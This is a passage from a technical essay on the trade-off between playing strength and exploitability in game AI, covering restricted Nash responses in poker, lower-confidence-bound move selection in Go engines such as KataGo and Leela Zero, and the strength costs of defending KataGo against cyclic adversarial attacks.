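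| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Winnings per round | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 1 |

A player who plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third gets two thirds of the maximum winnings with one third of the maximum exploitability. Up to that point, each 0.1 of exploitability adds 0.05 to the winnings. After that, the player has stopped playing scissors and can play more paper only by playing less rock, so each further 0.1 adds only 0.0125.

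A graph of the best possible winnings at each level of exploitability always has this general shape, never getting steeper as exploitability rises. If a player tosses a fair coin to choose between two strategies, its winnings are the average of the two, and its exploitability is at most the average, because the opponent that is worst for one strategy may not be the worst for the other. The graph therefore can't dip below a straight line between any two of its points. A player close to perfect safety often gives up a lot of winnings to remove the last bit of exploitability, while one that aims only at a single opponent can usually become much safer while giving up little of its winnings.

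### Restricted Nash responses

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measured this trade-off in poker. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and in a zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. The paper's method uses a model of an opponent's play to set up a modified game. In each hand, the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may play freely otherwise. The restricted Nash response is the player's strategy in an equilibrium of this modified game.

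When the opponent can play freely, it does as much damage as possible. The response therefore maximizes

p · (winnings against the model) − (1 − p) · (exploitability)

so no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the response is the safe strategy for p below 2/3, two thirds paper and one third rock for p between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper above that.

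Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. This game has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, so they computed strategies in a simplified version with about 6.45 × 10⁹ states and played them in the full game. They measured results in thousandths of a small bet per hand (mb). Always folding loses 750 mb. For each of seven poker programs, they computed an approximate best response, which aims only to win as much as possible from that program, and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100 mb in the simplified game. They also tested a near-equilibrium strategy, which is included with the seven programs in the table's averages.

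| Target program | Best response against target | Restricted Nash response against target | Near-equilibrium strategy against target | Best response, average | Restricted Nash response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 2170 | 582 | 93 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | 3 | 59 |
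| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 54 |

The best responses did well against their targets but badly against most other programs. The best response to A60 won 2170 mb from A60 but lost 620 mb to the near-equilibrium strategy. Johanson and colleagues also varied p for two of the targets, PsOpti4 and A80. The graphs for both targets rise steeply and then flatten, and exploitability reaches several thousand mb at the far end.

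The near-equilibrium strategy averaged 56 mb, and four of the seven restricted responses did better. But each response's average includes its result against the opponent it was designed to exploit. The response to A60 averaged 78 mb overall but only about 7 mb without A60, while the near-equilibrium strategy averaged about 51 mb against those same opponents. In a fairer test, a program switched between four restricted responses during 1,000-hand matches, depending on which was winning. It won more than the near-equilibrium strategy against two programs from other developers that it had not prepared for. A similar program that switched between best responses did poorly against them.

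Playing strength depends heavily on how a contest counts results. The near-equilibrium strategy won only 93 mb per hand from A60, compared with 2170 for the best response, but it lost to none of the seven programs. If only the winner of a long match counts, the smaller margin is almost as good. If total winnings count, the safe strategy's caution is a serious disadvantage. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) reports that the winners of two competitions scored on total winnings had lost to some opponents but taken large sums from the weakest. Go and chess ratings count only the result of each game, so winning by a larger margin does not raise a player's rating.

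### When the model of the opponent is wrong

A restricted Nash response works well only if its model of the opponent is accurate. Johanson and Bowling studied a poker program similar to Orange, which bets too aggressively and has an exploitability of 28 mb. They modelled the program from hands they had watched it play, and assumed it would call in any situation they hadn't seen. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the response more exploitable and reduced its winnings, until it did worse than an equilibrium strategy.

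Their remedy, the data-biased response, replaces the single p with a separate probability for each situation. In one version, this probability is zero for a situation that does not appear in the data and rises in proportion to the number of observations, up to a chosen maximum at ten. The opponent in the modified game can therefore play as damagingly as possible in situations with no data. With a million observed hands, the winnings from Orange stayed below 20 mb. With only 100 or 1,000 hands, the method gained very little over the equilibrium strategy, but at any maximum below 1 it also became only slightly more exploitable.

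This is a form of uncertainty aversion that depends on how much evidence the player has in each situation. The player loses less strength than it would by assuming the worst everywhere, because it still uses the model where the data are good. But the method relies on counting observations, so, like a penalty based on visit counts, it wouldn't help against the cyclic attack.

Exploiting real opponents is also harder than these examples suggest. Ganzfried (2025) writes in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that opponent modelling has had quite limited success so far in games with hidden information. A player who gives up some safety to exploit an opponent may therefore gain less than calculated.

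### Exploiting mistakes without giving up safety

Sometimes a player can exploit an opponent and still guarantee at least the game's value on average. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies this in games that the same two players play repeatedly. The player starts safely, tracks how much the opponent's mistakes have given away, and later risks no more than that amount.

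In Kuhn poker, for example, the deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and either can bet one more chip. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists the equilibrium strategies, under which the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. In one of them, the first player always starts by passing. If the second player then bets, the first player folds a jack, always calls with a king, and calls with a queen one time in three.

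Suppose the second player always bets a queen after a pass, when it should pass instead. The bet gains nothing against a jack, because the first player folds a hand that would have lost anyway, and it loses an extra chip against a king. The first player has the king and the second the queen in one deal out of six, so the first player gains 1/6 of a chip per hand from the mistake. Its average result rises from −1/18 to +1/9 without any change in its own strategy. After 12 hands, it is on average two chips ahead of the game's value. It can now risk up to two chips on exploiting the opponent, and even if the gamble fails, its expected total is no worse than the value.

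This doesn't work in rock-paper-scissors. The safe strategy breaks even on average against every opponent, however badly they play, so it never builds up winnings it could risk.

The reserve matters because an opponent may play badly on purpose. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) tested exploitation methods in versions of Kuhn poker. One opponent played at random for 100 hands, then switched to a best response for the next 900. A player that makes itself exploitable to take advantage of the random play can lose its gains after the switch. They also point out that such methods need an equilibrium strategy, which is usually known only in small games. In no-limit Texas Hold'em, successful programs compute an equilibrium of a simplified version, so they can't guarantee the value of the full game.

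### Programs that can't play perfectly

No Go program comes close to playing perfectly on a full-sized board, so the argument about perfect players doesn't settle whether a real program has to trade strength for safety. An evaluator of limited size may give nearly the same score to two positions that need different moves. When it can't tell such positions apart, the conflict found by Tsipras and colleagues returns.

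Suppose a program can't tell whether a ring of its own stones is in danger, so it must either ignore every ring or use a move to defend each one. Defending always saves the ring but lowers the chance of winning by 0.02, while ignoring a ring in danger loses the game. If one ring in 1,000 is in danger in ordinary games, ignoring them all lowers the chance of winning by about 0.001 per ring, a twentieth as much as defending. Against an adversary, every ring is in danger, and a program that ignores them loses every time. Defending is the better policy only when more than one ring in 50 is in danger. A program that could tell which rings were in danger could defend only those.

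Extra search can help a program tell them apart, but it takes more time. Better training may also help. Tseng and colleagues note that amateurs easily learn to recognise the cyclic shapes, while strong networks fail to, even after training on many examples. This suggests that the weakness comes from how the networks learn, since knowing about these shapes doesn't prevent a human from playing other positions well. But those amateurs are far weaker than KataGo in ordinary games, so their example doesn't show that a network of KataGo's size can learn to handle the shapes without getting worse at something else. Tseng and colleagues used a higher proportion of games against adversaries in training than KataGo's developer did, because robustness was their priority and they were more willing to accept some loss of ordinary playing strength.

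## Cautious move choice in Go engines

Some Go programs, including Leela Zero and KataGo, use a lower confidence bound (LCB) to choose the move they play. Their developers adopted it to win more ordinary games. Leela Zero, which is open source, switched to LCB with version 0.17 in April 2019, years before Wang and colleagues published their attack on KataGo.

### From visit counts to LCB

A program can play the move with the most visits. A high visit count is good evidence for a move, because the search mostly returns to moves that keep scoring well. But visit counts never go down, so if the search finds a refutation of the leading move late, that move may still finish with the most visits.

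LCB uses the scores as well as the count. For each move c, the program computes

LCB(c) = m(c) − k · σ(c) / √n(c)

and plays the move with the highest result. Here m is the average of the scores in the move's branch, σ is their standard deviation, n is the number of visits, and k is again the degree of caution. As before, σ/√n assumes that the errors are independent.

Suppose k is 5. Move A averaged 0.60 over its first 500 visits, but then the search found a strong reply, and the next 100 visits averaged 0.30. Two other moves have fewer visits.

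| Move | Visits | Average | Standard deviation | LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.526 |
| B | 200 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.552 |
| C | 12 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.591 |

A program that chooses moves by visit count plays A, although the latest scores suggest that A is worth only about 0.30. LCB ranks B above A, but it ranks C above both on the basis of 12 visits that may all have reached much the same position. So few visits give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so the rule also needs a minimum number of visits. If a move must have at least 15% as many visits as the most visited move, the threshold here is 90, and the program plays B.

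LCB may not be more cautious than the rule it replaces. Choosing by visit count is already conservative, since the program won't play a promising move until the search has visited it more than any other. LCB, by contrast, can choose a move with far fewer visits. In the example, a program that took the highest average among the moves with at least 90 visits would also play B, so the improvement comes from using the scores rather than from the subtraction.

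The subtraction can even do harm. If B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, its LCB would drop to 0.517 and the program would go back to A, the refuted move. So when LCB beats visit counts in test games, that doesn't prove the penalty for uncertainty made the program stronger. Playing LCB against a version that chooses the move with the highest average, with the same minimum number of visits for both, would come closer to measuring the penalty's effect.

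### How much strength LCB adds

Leela Zero's release notes list the change as an improvement to "root move selection" and give no Elo figure. KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!*, a page that collects several of the project's release notes, puts the gain from fixing an LCB bug at "perhaps around 10 Elo". Before version 1.8.0, the bug stopped LCB from acting on the move with the highest policy probability.

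Ten Elo points correspond to an expected score of about 51.4%. A match between two versions needs about 4,600 games before its margin of error shrinks to ten points, so gains like this are hard to measure precisely. The figure also covers only part of what LCB does. Version 1.12.0 made the rule smoother and extended it to moves with fewer visits, which according to the notes was a mild gain for searches with few visits.

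There is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's creator, David Wu, found that LCB made the program stronger in evaluation games, where KataGo uses it by default. Choosing the final move this way doesn't appear to weaken KataGo against ordinary opponents. A larger k or a penalty inside the tree still could.

### Why KataGo switches LCB off in training

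KataGo doesn't use LCB in the self-play games that train its network. According to Tseng and colleagues, Wu found that LCB slowed training even though it made the program play better. They don't say why, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

One possible reason is that the network learns from the results of the moves it actually plays. Suppose the evaluator underrates a certain kind of attack, and scores after it vary a lot. A program using LCB would tend to play something else, so the game would not show how the attack turns out, and the network would go on underrating it. Choosing uncertain moves loses some games, but those games still provide useful training data.

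Wu's method for repairing KataGo's mistakes in joseki (standard corner sequences) fits this explanation. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, posting as lightvector, he described starting training games from positions that include moves KataGo overlooks. If the moves turn out well when KataGo plays the positions out, the network learns to consider them. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* also attributes part of the inefficiency of self-play to too little exploration of highly uncertain positions. Its method starts extra games from such positions, using moves that came second in the search.

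LCB might also give the policy output a worse training target. This output normally learns to predict the distribution of visits, which changes gradually during the search, while the move with the highest LCB can switch suddenly when two moves are close. If the training data followed those switches, the policy would learn partly from noise. A developer could test this by playing moves chosen by LCB while still training the policy on visit counts. If progress remained slow, the loss of variety in the games would be the more likely cause.

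Other settings change in the same direction between training and matches, because the program has to try moves of unknown value in training but only has to win in a match. Tseng and colleagues list evaluation settings that turn off the random noise added to the root policy during training. These settings also set the temperature τ of the final move choice to 0.50 early in the game and 0.10 later. Under the rule that raises each move's weight to the power 1/τ, a move with half the leader's weight has a 20% chance of being chosen over the leader at 0.50 and about a 0.1% chance at 0.10.

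### Uncertainty inside the search

KataGo also uses uncertainty while it builds the tree, in three main ways. Only one is clearly optimistic about individual moves.

KataGo's network estimates its own error in a position. It learns to do this by comparing its evaluation with the search's evaluations over the next part of the game, so the estimate is large where the evaluation tends to change soon. The search then gives less weight to scores with a large predicted error. Suppose a branch contains two positions, one scored 0.70 and the other 0.50, and the first counts half as much because its predicted error is large. The weighting lowers their average from 0.60 to 0.567. If the first score were 0.30, the weighting would raise the average from 0.40 to 0.433.

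A second method adjusts how widely the engine searches. KataGo raises α, the exploration constant in the selection rule, in parts of the tree where values vary a lot and lowers it where they are nearly all the same. Tseng and colleagues list this scaling at a strength of 0.85. If the rule multiplies α by 1 + 0.85 · (v/v₀ − 1), where v is the local spread and v₀ a typical one, then twice the usual spread multiplies α by 1.85 and half the usual spread multiplies it by about 0.58. The program therefore spends more visits on alternatives in sharp positions than in quiet ones.

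The third is an optimistic policy. KataGo trains an additional policy output that gives more weight to cases where the player did much better than the evaluator predicted. For example, the ordinary policy gives a low probability to a sacrifice that usually fails but occasionally wins the game, so the search may never examine it. The optimistic policy raises that probability, which makes the search more likely to check whether the sacrifice works in the current position. Tseng and colleagues list optimism settings of 1.0 inside the tree but only 0.2 at the root, so the search applies less optimism to the program's immediate move than to later ones.

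KataGo's release notes give combined figures for most search changes, which makes it hard to tell what each method contributes.

| Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| LCB bug fix (version 1.8.0) | about 10 Elo |
| Correcting the evaluator's bias within the tree (version 1.8.0) | 20 to 50 Elo |
| All changes to the search in version 1.9.0 | about 75 Elo |
| Retuned settings and a new rule for untried moves, together | 15 to 40 Elo |
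| Smoother LCB (version 1.12.0) | "mild", with few visits |

The 75-point gain is for the same network with a better search, and it corresponds to an expected score of about 61% against the previous version. According to the notes, older or smaller networks might gain half as much, though nobody had tested this. The networks introduced with version 1.8.0 had extra outputs that the developer hoped to use in later searches, so part of the gain in 1.9.0 may come from those outputs, possibly including the error estimates. All these figures come from old versions, and KaTrain, a program for studying Go games, now includes KataGo 1.18.1.

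### Bold exploration and cautious commitment

Roughly, these programs are optimistic during the search and cautious when choosing the final move. This makes sense because a visit to a bad move uses only a tiny part of the search and returns scores that show the move is bad, while playing a bad move can lose the game. Oren and colleagues' experiments with a positive β follow the same logic.

A program also has to explore a move before anything it finds there can change its decision. Wu described this limit in a KataGo feature that lets users add a bonus or a penalty to chosen patterns of moves. A bonus has no effect until the search visits the move, so a user who wants KataGo to play an unlikely move may see no change. If there is an alternative of similar value, a mild penalty on a move KataGo already likes works more reliably, because the search is certain to visit that move. A program can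 therefore apply caution to moves its search has already found, but it has to apply optimism earlier, or the search won't find the moves that optimism would favor.

Programs also use pessimistic estimates during the search. The *Alphazero Primer*, published by the developers of the chess program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), describes how Lc0 treats moves it hasn't visited yet. These moves have no average value of their own, so the search needs a starting value. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which these engines are modelled, used zero, the value of a draw. Lc0 instead takes the parent position's average and subtracts an amount based on the total policy probability of the moves already tried, because untried moves usually have lower policy probabilities and are probably worse. The method first appeared in the Go program Leela Zero, which later adopted LCB (lower confidence bound).

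This pessimism about untried moves saves visits. An empty Go board has 361 points, and a search that tried every legal move in every position would have few visits left for reading ahead. KataGo's later rule for untried moves depends on how the tried moves turn out. If they are worse than expected, the search looks more at new moves, and if they are better, it uses more visits to check the moves it has already tried.

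Weighting scores by predicted error can make the program keep a doubtful move or reject it, so it doesn't fit the simple pattern either. All these methods are meant to spend visits where they are likely to change the decision and to rely less on scores that are likely to be wrong. Optimism and caution do this at different stages. The developers kept whatever won more games, but none of those test games were against an opponent trained to exploit the program's mistakes.

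### KataGo against an exact solver

Elo figures compare one version of a program with another, so they don't measure how often either plays the right move. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo with perfect play in endgame puzzles, where most of the board is settled and small areas remain. A program that solves these areas separately and combines the results can work out exactly which moves win.

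The researchers, from the University of Alberta, started with 22 published problems in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used modified versions with clearer boundaries between the areas, and two larger sets derived from some of these problems. They tested KataGo with a strong network and a much smaller one, choosing moves either directly from the policy output or after a search of 100 visits. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo chose a move that preserves the best result, averaged over five runs.

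| Set | Positions | Small network, no search | Small network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one problem | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

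The original problems usually have only one or two correct moves, while many positions in the larger sets have four to ten. KataGo also played whole endgames against the solver, using the strong network and 500 visits per move. A single mistake is enough to lose a game decided by half a point, and KataGo kept the win 90.8% of the time when it started from the positions in the perfect games.

The team then doubled the search ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits. The small network improved steadily on most sets but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. Neither network found the answer in one of the smaller positions with any amount of search. Husna and Müller also mention an earlier study of Leela Chess Zero, in which a short search sometimes replaced the network's correct suggestion with a mistake.

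To see what was going wrong, they tracked each move's win rate, LCB, visits and average value through longer searches of two difficult positions. In one of them, only one move wins, but KataGo didn't evaluate the position as won. It gave every move a win rate and an LCB below 0.4, and after 25,600 visits it was spending almost all further visits on a losing move.

In the other position, four moves win. KataGo began to choose one of them after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing move as the search grew longer. The win rate, LCB and average value of the losing moves all stayed high. Because these scores didn't separate the winning moves from the losing ones, choosing by win rate or LCB instead of visits would not have fixed the problem. Husna and Müller examined only these two failures in such detail and did not count how often each rule would have found the right move. Their results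 don't show which rule works best, but they do show that all of the rules can fail in the same position.

They also found that KataGo is better at finding a winning move than at finding the most valuable one. In 125 positions from the perfect games, the strong network with 100 visits chose a winning move 97.6% of the time, but the move with the greatest local value only 85% of the time. In 345 parts of the single problem, the figures were 100% and 73.8%. The authors think KataGo searches for any win and hasn't learned small differences between moves. Choosing a less valuable winning move doesn't change the result if KataGo makes no later mistakes, and an LCB on win probability doesn't favor a larger margin.

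### Errors that the spread doesn't reveal

LCB measures how much the scores in a branch vary. It can therefore detect a move that looks good in some continuations and bad in others, as move A did after the search found the strong reply, but not an error that all the scores share. In the endgame position with four winning moves, thousands of visits produced confident scores for losing moves.

KataGo's predicted error looks more promising, since it is learned in training and doesn't depend on how much the current scores disagree. But the network learns to predict its error by comparing its evaluation with evaluations from the next part of the game. During the long build-up of a cyclic attack, each evaluation closely matches the next, so a network trained on such a game would learn that its error there is small. This is an inference from the training method, and a network might learn to recognise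 the danger in some other way. Even then, the weighting would only reduce the influence of the doubtful scores. If every score in the branch is wrong in the same direction, halving all their weights leaves their average unchanged.

The bias correction in KataGo 1.8.0 comes closer to addressing shared errors. The search compares the evaluator's score for a position with what it later finds below that position. If the same discrepancy appears after similar local moves, the search adjusts the scores of other positions of that kind, so one discovery can correct many evaluations. However, the search must first reach a position where the evaluator's score reveals the mistake, and in the attack on KataGo the capture is often too many moves ahead.

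Tseng and colleagues' evaluation settings include LCB, weighting by predicted error, spread-scaled exploration, optimistic policy and the bias correction, but programs using them still lost most of their games to several newly trained adversaries. The methods may still weaken an adversary that hasn't trained against them. One adversary won far more often in training than in evaluation, presumably because KataGo played better with the evaluation settings. To close the gap, the team turned on LCB and the optimistic policy for KataGo during training. The finished adversary won 65% of its games against a December 2023 network making 4,096 visits per move.

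## What defending Go networks cost in playing strength

No one appears to have published a test of an uncertainty-penalizing search against both ordinary opponents and trained Go adversaries. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to protect KataGo in other ways. Nearly all of these retrained or redesigned the network and left the search unchanged, so the resulting loss of strength is only a rough guide to what a cautious search would lose.

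### A ban on early passing

One defence does restrict KataGo's moves directly. To prevent early passes, Wang and colleagues added a rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside territory the opponent can never take.

The researchers also played the network with the rule against the same network without it. The version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games with no search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits per move. Its combined score of 45.9% corresponds to a loss of about 29 Elo points, with a margin of error of about 15. This result would be unlikely if the rule did not weaken the network, though the researchers describe the two versions as about equally strong.

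They don't explain the loss. One possible cause is seki, a local standoff in which whichever side moves first loses its stones. A player who isn't allowed to pass may have to make that move. The rule applies in every game, even against opponents who would never try the trick. A penalty on uncertain moves would have the same drawback.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in adversarial training. They started with the original cyclic adversary and the June 2022 KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had attacked. In each of nine rounds, they trained the network against the current adversary until the network's win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved network. In training, the network played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

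The final network, v9, has an estimated rating of 5017 at 4,096 visits. That is far above any human, but 107 points below the starting network with the same search. With that deficit, v9's expected score against the starting network is about 35%, and in a direct match the starting network won 66% of the games. The loss is larger than the gain of about 75 points that lightvector reported for all the search improvements in KataGo 1.9.0.

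In return, v9 became nearly immune to the adversaries it had trained against. But a final adversary, trained against v9 itself, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The starting network had lost 97% of its games to its own adversary at 4,096 visits. Training the final adversary, including the earlier rounds it built on, took 26% as much computing as training v9. Another adversary, trained without access to the intermediate networks, took less than 5% as much computing as v9 and beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096.

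Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on the opponents. Suppose a program plays some games against adversaries trained to beat it and the rest against ordinary opponents as strong as the starting network, all at 4,096 visits. Per game, v9 scores about 0.15 less than the starting network against ordinary opponents and 0.38 more against adversaries, so its average score is higher only if more than about 28% of its games are against adversaries.

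### How much of the loss comes from the defence

Learning to resist the attack may not have caused the whole 107-point loss, because the team's training settings also differed from KataGo's usual ones in several ways. To find out, the team would have needed to train a control network from the same starting point with the same settings but only on self-play, and they don't report one.

To simplify the programming, the researchers switched off many of the features that add variety to KataGo's self-play or make it more efficient. These included handicap games, random changes to komi (the points White receives for moving second), and games that branch off from earlier games. They also used a single set of rules. In training, the network searched 300 visits per move, while KataGo's official run used at least 1,500 for the searches used to train its policy output. Less varied games and shallower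 searches could weaken a network even if it never played an adversary.

Restarting training can also weaken the network. With KataGo's default learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, the team saw a large initial drop in strength, so they reduced the rate tenfold. They chose which version to carry into the next round mainly by how well it beat the adversary.

All nine networks were slightly weaker than the starting network at every visit count tested, up to 4,096. The loss therefore appeared in the first round, when the network had faced only one adversary. Such an early loss would be expected if the settings caused much of it, but a single round of adversary games could also have caused it.

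The figure also might not hold against other opponents, because v9's rating comes from games against the starting network. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the Elo ratings of fixed programs varied significantly when other programs joined or left the test group. Against an unrelated engine, v9 might lose more or fewer than 107 points.

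### Choosing the share of adversary games

Before the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues tested how much adversary data they could train the network on without weakening it. They collected games between KataGo and the original adversary and mixed them with recent self-play games from KataGo's official run. They then trained the starting network for 25 million steps on each of ten mixtures, with self-play data making up between 25% and 99% of the mixture.

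The network often did much worse against a frozen copy of itself when self-play made up 80% or less of its training data, and it learned to beat the adversary more slowly when the share was 95% or more. The team chose 90%, which seemed to give fast progress without a loss of general strength. A self-play game produces twice as much policy data as a game against the adversary, because the network learns from both sides' moves instead of only its own, so a mix of 82% self-play games and 18% adversary games gives about 90% self-play data.

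The loss in playing strength rises unevenly with the share of adversary data. Between roughly 10% and 20%, a small increase in that share can turn a small loss into a large one. One likely explanation is that the network loses some of its skill in ordinary positions when it trains on too few of them. The adversary's games are poor practice for ordinary play because the adversary repeats one strange plan and otherwise plays badly.

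Although 90% seemed safe in the trial, v9 lost 107 points. The nine rounds lasted 256 million steps, about ten times as long as each trial, so a loss too small to notice in the trial could have grown. The trial also used self-play games from KataGo's official run, made with all the usual features, while the nine rounds used new games made with many of those features switched off, which is another reason to suspect the settings. Training the starting network for 256 million steps on self-play alone, with the features still off, would help separate the two explanations.

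### KataGo's own adversarial training

David Wu used a much smaller share of adversarial games in KataGo's official training. In December 2022, he began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other versions. By comparison, about 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from unusual positions of any kind, many chosen to correct ordinary weaknesses such as joseki mistakes.

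Nobody has trained a matching KataGo network without the cyclic positions, so their effect on its Elo rating is unknown. Any loss is probably small, because even if the games with these positions taught the network nothing about ordinary play, they would replace less than 1% of its training data. Tseng and colleagues rated the December 2023 network at 3951 with only 64 visits per move and the May 2024 network at 3967, so KataGo didn't become weaker over those months.

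The small share was enough to teach KataGo to beat the original attack. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that the May 2023 network, playing without any search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games. Starting games with a ring already on the board spares the network the long setup, but learning was still slow. The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, whereas in the first of the nine rounds the network's progress had levelled off after 16 million. The delay mattered little because KataGo was going to keep training anyway.

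But each defence worked mainly against attacks the network had already seen. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The adversary that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network used a new version of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues trained another that won 91% of its games against the same network at 512 visits. It induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repetition stops it from recapturing. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May their win rates had fallen to 3% and 0%. Yet the team then adapted an older adversary to win 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, using less than 1% of the computing that had gone into that network.

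The larger share of adversary games may have given v9 broader protection. v9's final adversary also won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without having trained against it. The cyclic adversary trained against the December network won 5% of its games against v9. However, v9's adversary had trained for longer, and the two networks have different designs, so the share of adversary games may not be the reason.

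### Changing the network's design

When Wang and colleagues developed their attack, KataGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large rings. A transformer can combine information from distant points in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one through self-play to see whether it would resist the attack.

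An adversary adapted to the transformer still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits per move. The transformer was also inefficient. An earlier, eight-block version was about as strong as a ten-block convolutional network, but it had five times as many parameters and took about 300 GPU-days to train, compared with 121 for the convolutional network (a GPU-day is one graphics processor, here Nvidia's V100, running for one day). The final transformer reached an estimated rating of 3974 at 65,536 visits, slightly above the highest rating any human had achieved. KataGo's December 2023 network was about as strong with only 64 visits, although it had received almost 60 times as much training.

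The team also tested both kinds of network against the original cyclic adversary throughout their training. As the networks became stronger, they became more vulnerable. At the same playing strength, the transformer was slightly less vulnerable than the convolutional network.

A network that resists one adversary may still be exploitable by others, and a weak network may resist an attack by accident, as an early version of KataGo seems to have done by playing needless defensive moves. Tseng and colleagues describe something similar in people. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but can remove stones an adversary would have used later. When they learn that those stones can't escape, they stop capturing them and lose this protection. A network could likewise become more vulnerable as it learns to stop wasting moves, even if strength and safety don't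 conflict in general.

Whether stronger programs are harder to mislead also depends on the kind of error being tested. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) compares four Go programs on positions altered to mislead them. The stronger a program was, the harder its policy output was to mislead, with KataGo first. The ranking for value outputs didn't follow playing strength, since Leela Zero came first and KataGo third. A stronger program therefore may not have more reliable value estimates for a cautious search to use.

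Mixing transformer blocks with convolutional ones made a Go network both stronger and more resistant to the cyclic attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a mixed network and a purely convolutional one, each with ten blocks, on a million games between strong human players. Each played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks with five seconds of thinking time per move. The mixed network scored 60.9% and the convolutional one 53.6%, a difference of about 52 Elo points. In a test based on 24 existing games by the cyclic adversary, the attack's measured probability of success fell from 70.44% to 23.91%.

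The order of the blocks mattered. Among six-block networks for a 9-by-9 board, one with two convolutional blocks followed by a transformer block, then the same three again, scored 60.8%. The purely convolutional network scored 54.6% and the pure transformer 39.9%. The best mixed network took about 49% longer than the convolutional one to evaluate a position, but won more games when both had the same thinking time.

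So a defence doesn't always make a program weaker. But Ju and colleagues used games from an adversary trained against a different network and didn't train a new adversary against their own network. KataGo and v9 also did well against old adversaries and then lost to new ones.

Transformers are no longer a weaker choice for Go. The release notes for KataGo 1.16.5 list experimental support for training them, and KataGo later released transformer networks for general use. AI Sensei, which sells analysis of Go games, says the strongest of these networks gives significantly better analysis at essentially the same speed. AI Sensei doesn't report any tests against adversaries. Developers can now adopt transformers for their strength alone, but Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect them to stop the cyclic attack.

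### The cost of slower search

A cautious search can also lose strength if estimating the uncertainty takes extra computing time, because the program then makes fewer visits before it has to move.

The June 2022 network's ratings give a rough idea of what those visits are worth. It is rated 2738 at one visit and about 5124 at 4,096, a gain of about 2,390 points over twelve doublings, or about 200 points per doubling on average. A doubling probably adds less at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues' transformer gained 111 points between 32,768 and 65,536 visits, and Wang and colleagues' estimate for an older KataGo network is about 148 points per doubling.

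If each doubling adds g points and a defence makes each visit c times as expensive, then at fixed thinking time the program loses

g · log₂(c)

points. The same rule shows how much more search v9 would need to make up its 107 points. At 200 points per doubling it needs about 45% more visits, and at 111 points it needs nearly twice as many.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to evaluate every position with several separately trained networks and measure how much they disagree. Four networks of the same size take about four times as long as one, so the program gets a quarter of the visits in the same time. Losing two doublings of visits lowers its strength by about 400 points, at 200 points per doubling. The table gives the estimated loss for several amounts of extra work.

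| Method | Time per visit | Loss at 200 points per doubling | Loss at 111 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small extra calculation | 1.1 times | 28 | 15 |
| Four networks on a tenth of positions | 1.3 times | 76 | 42 |
| Two networks on every position | 2 times | 200 | 111 |
| Four networks on every position | 4 times | 400 | 222 |

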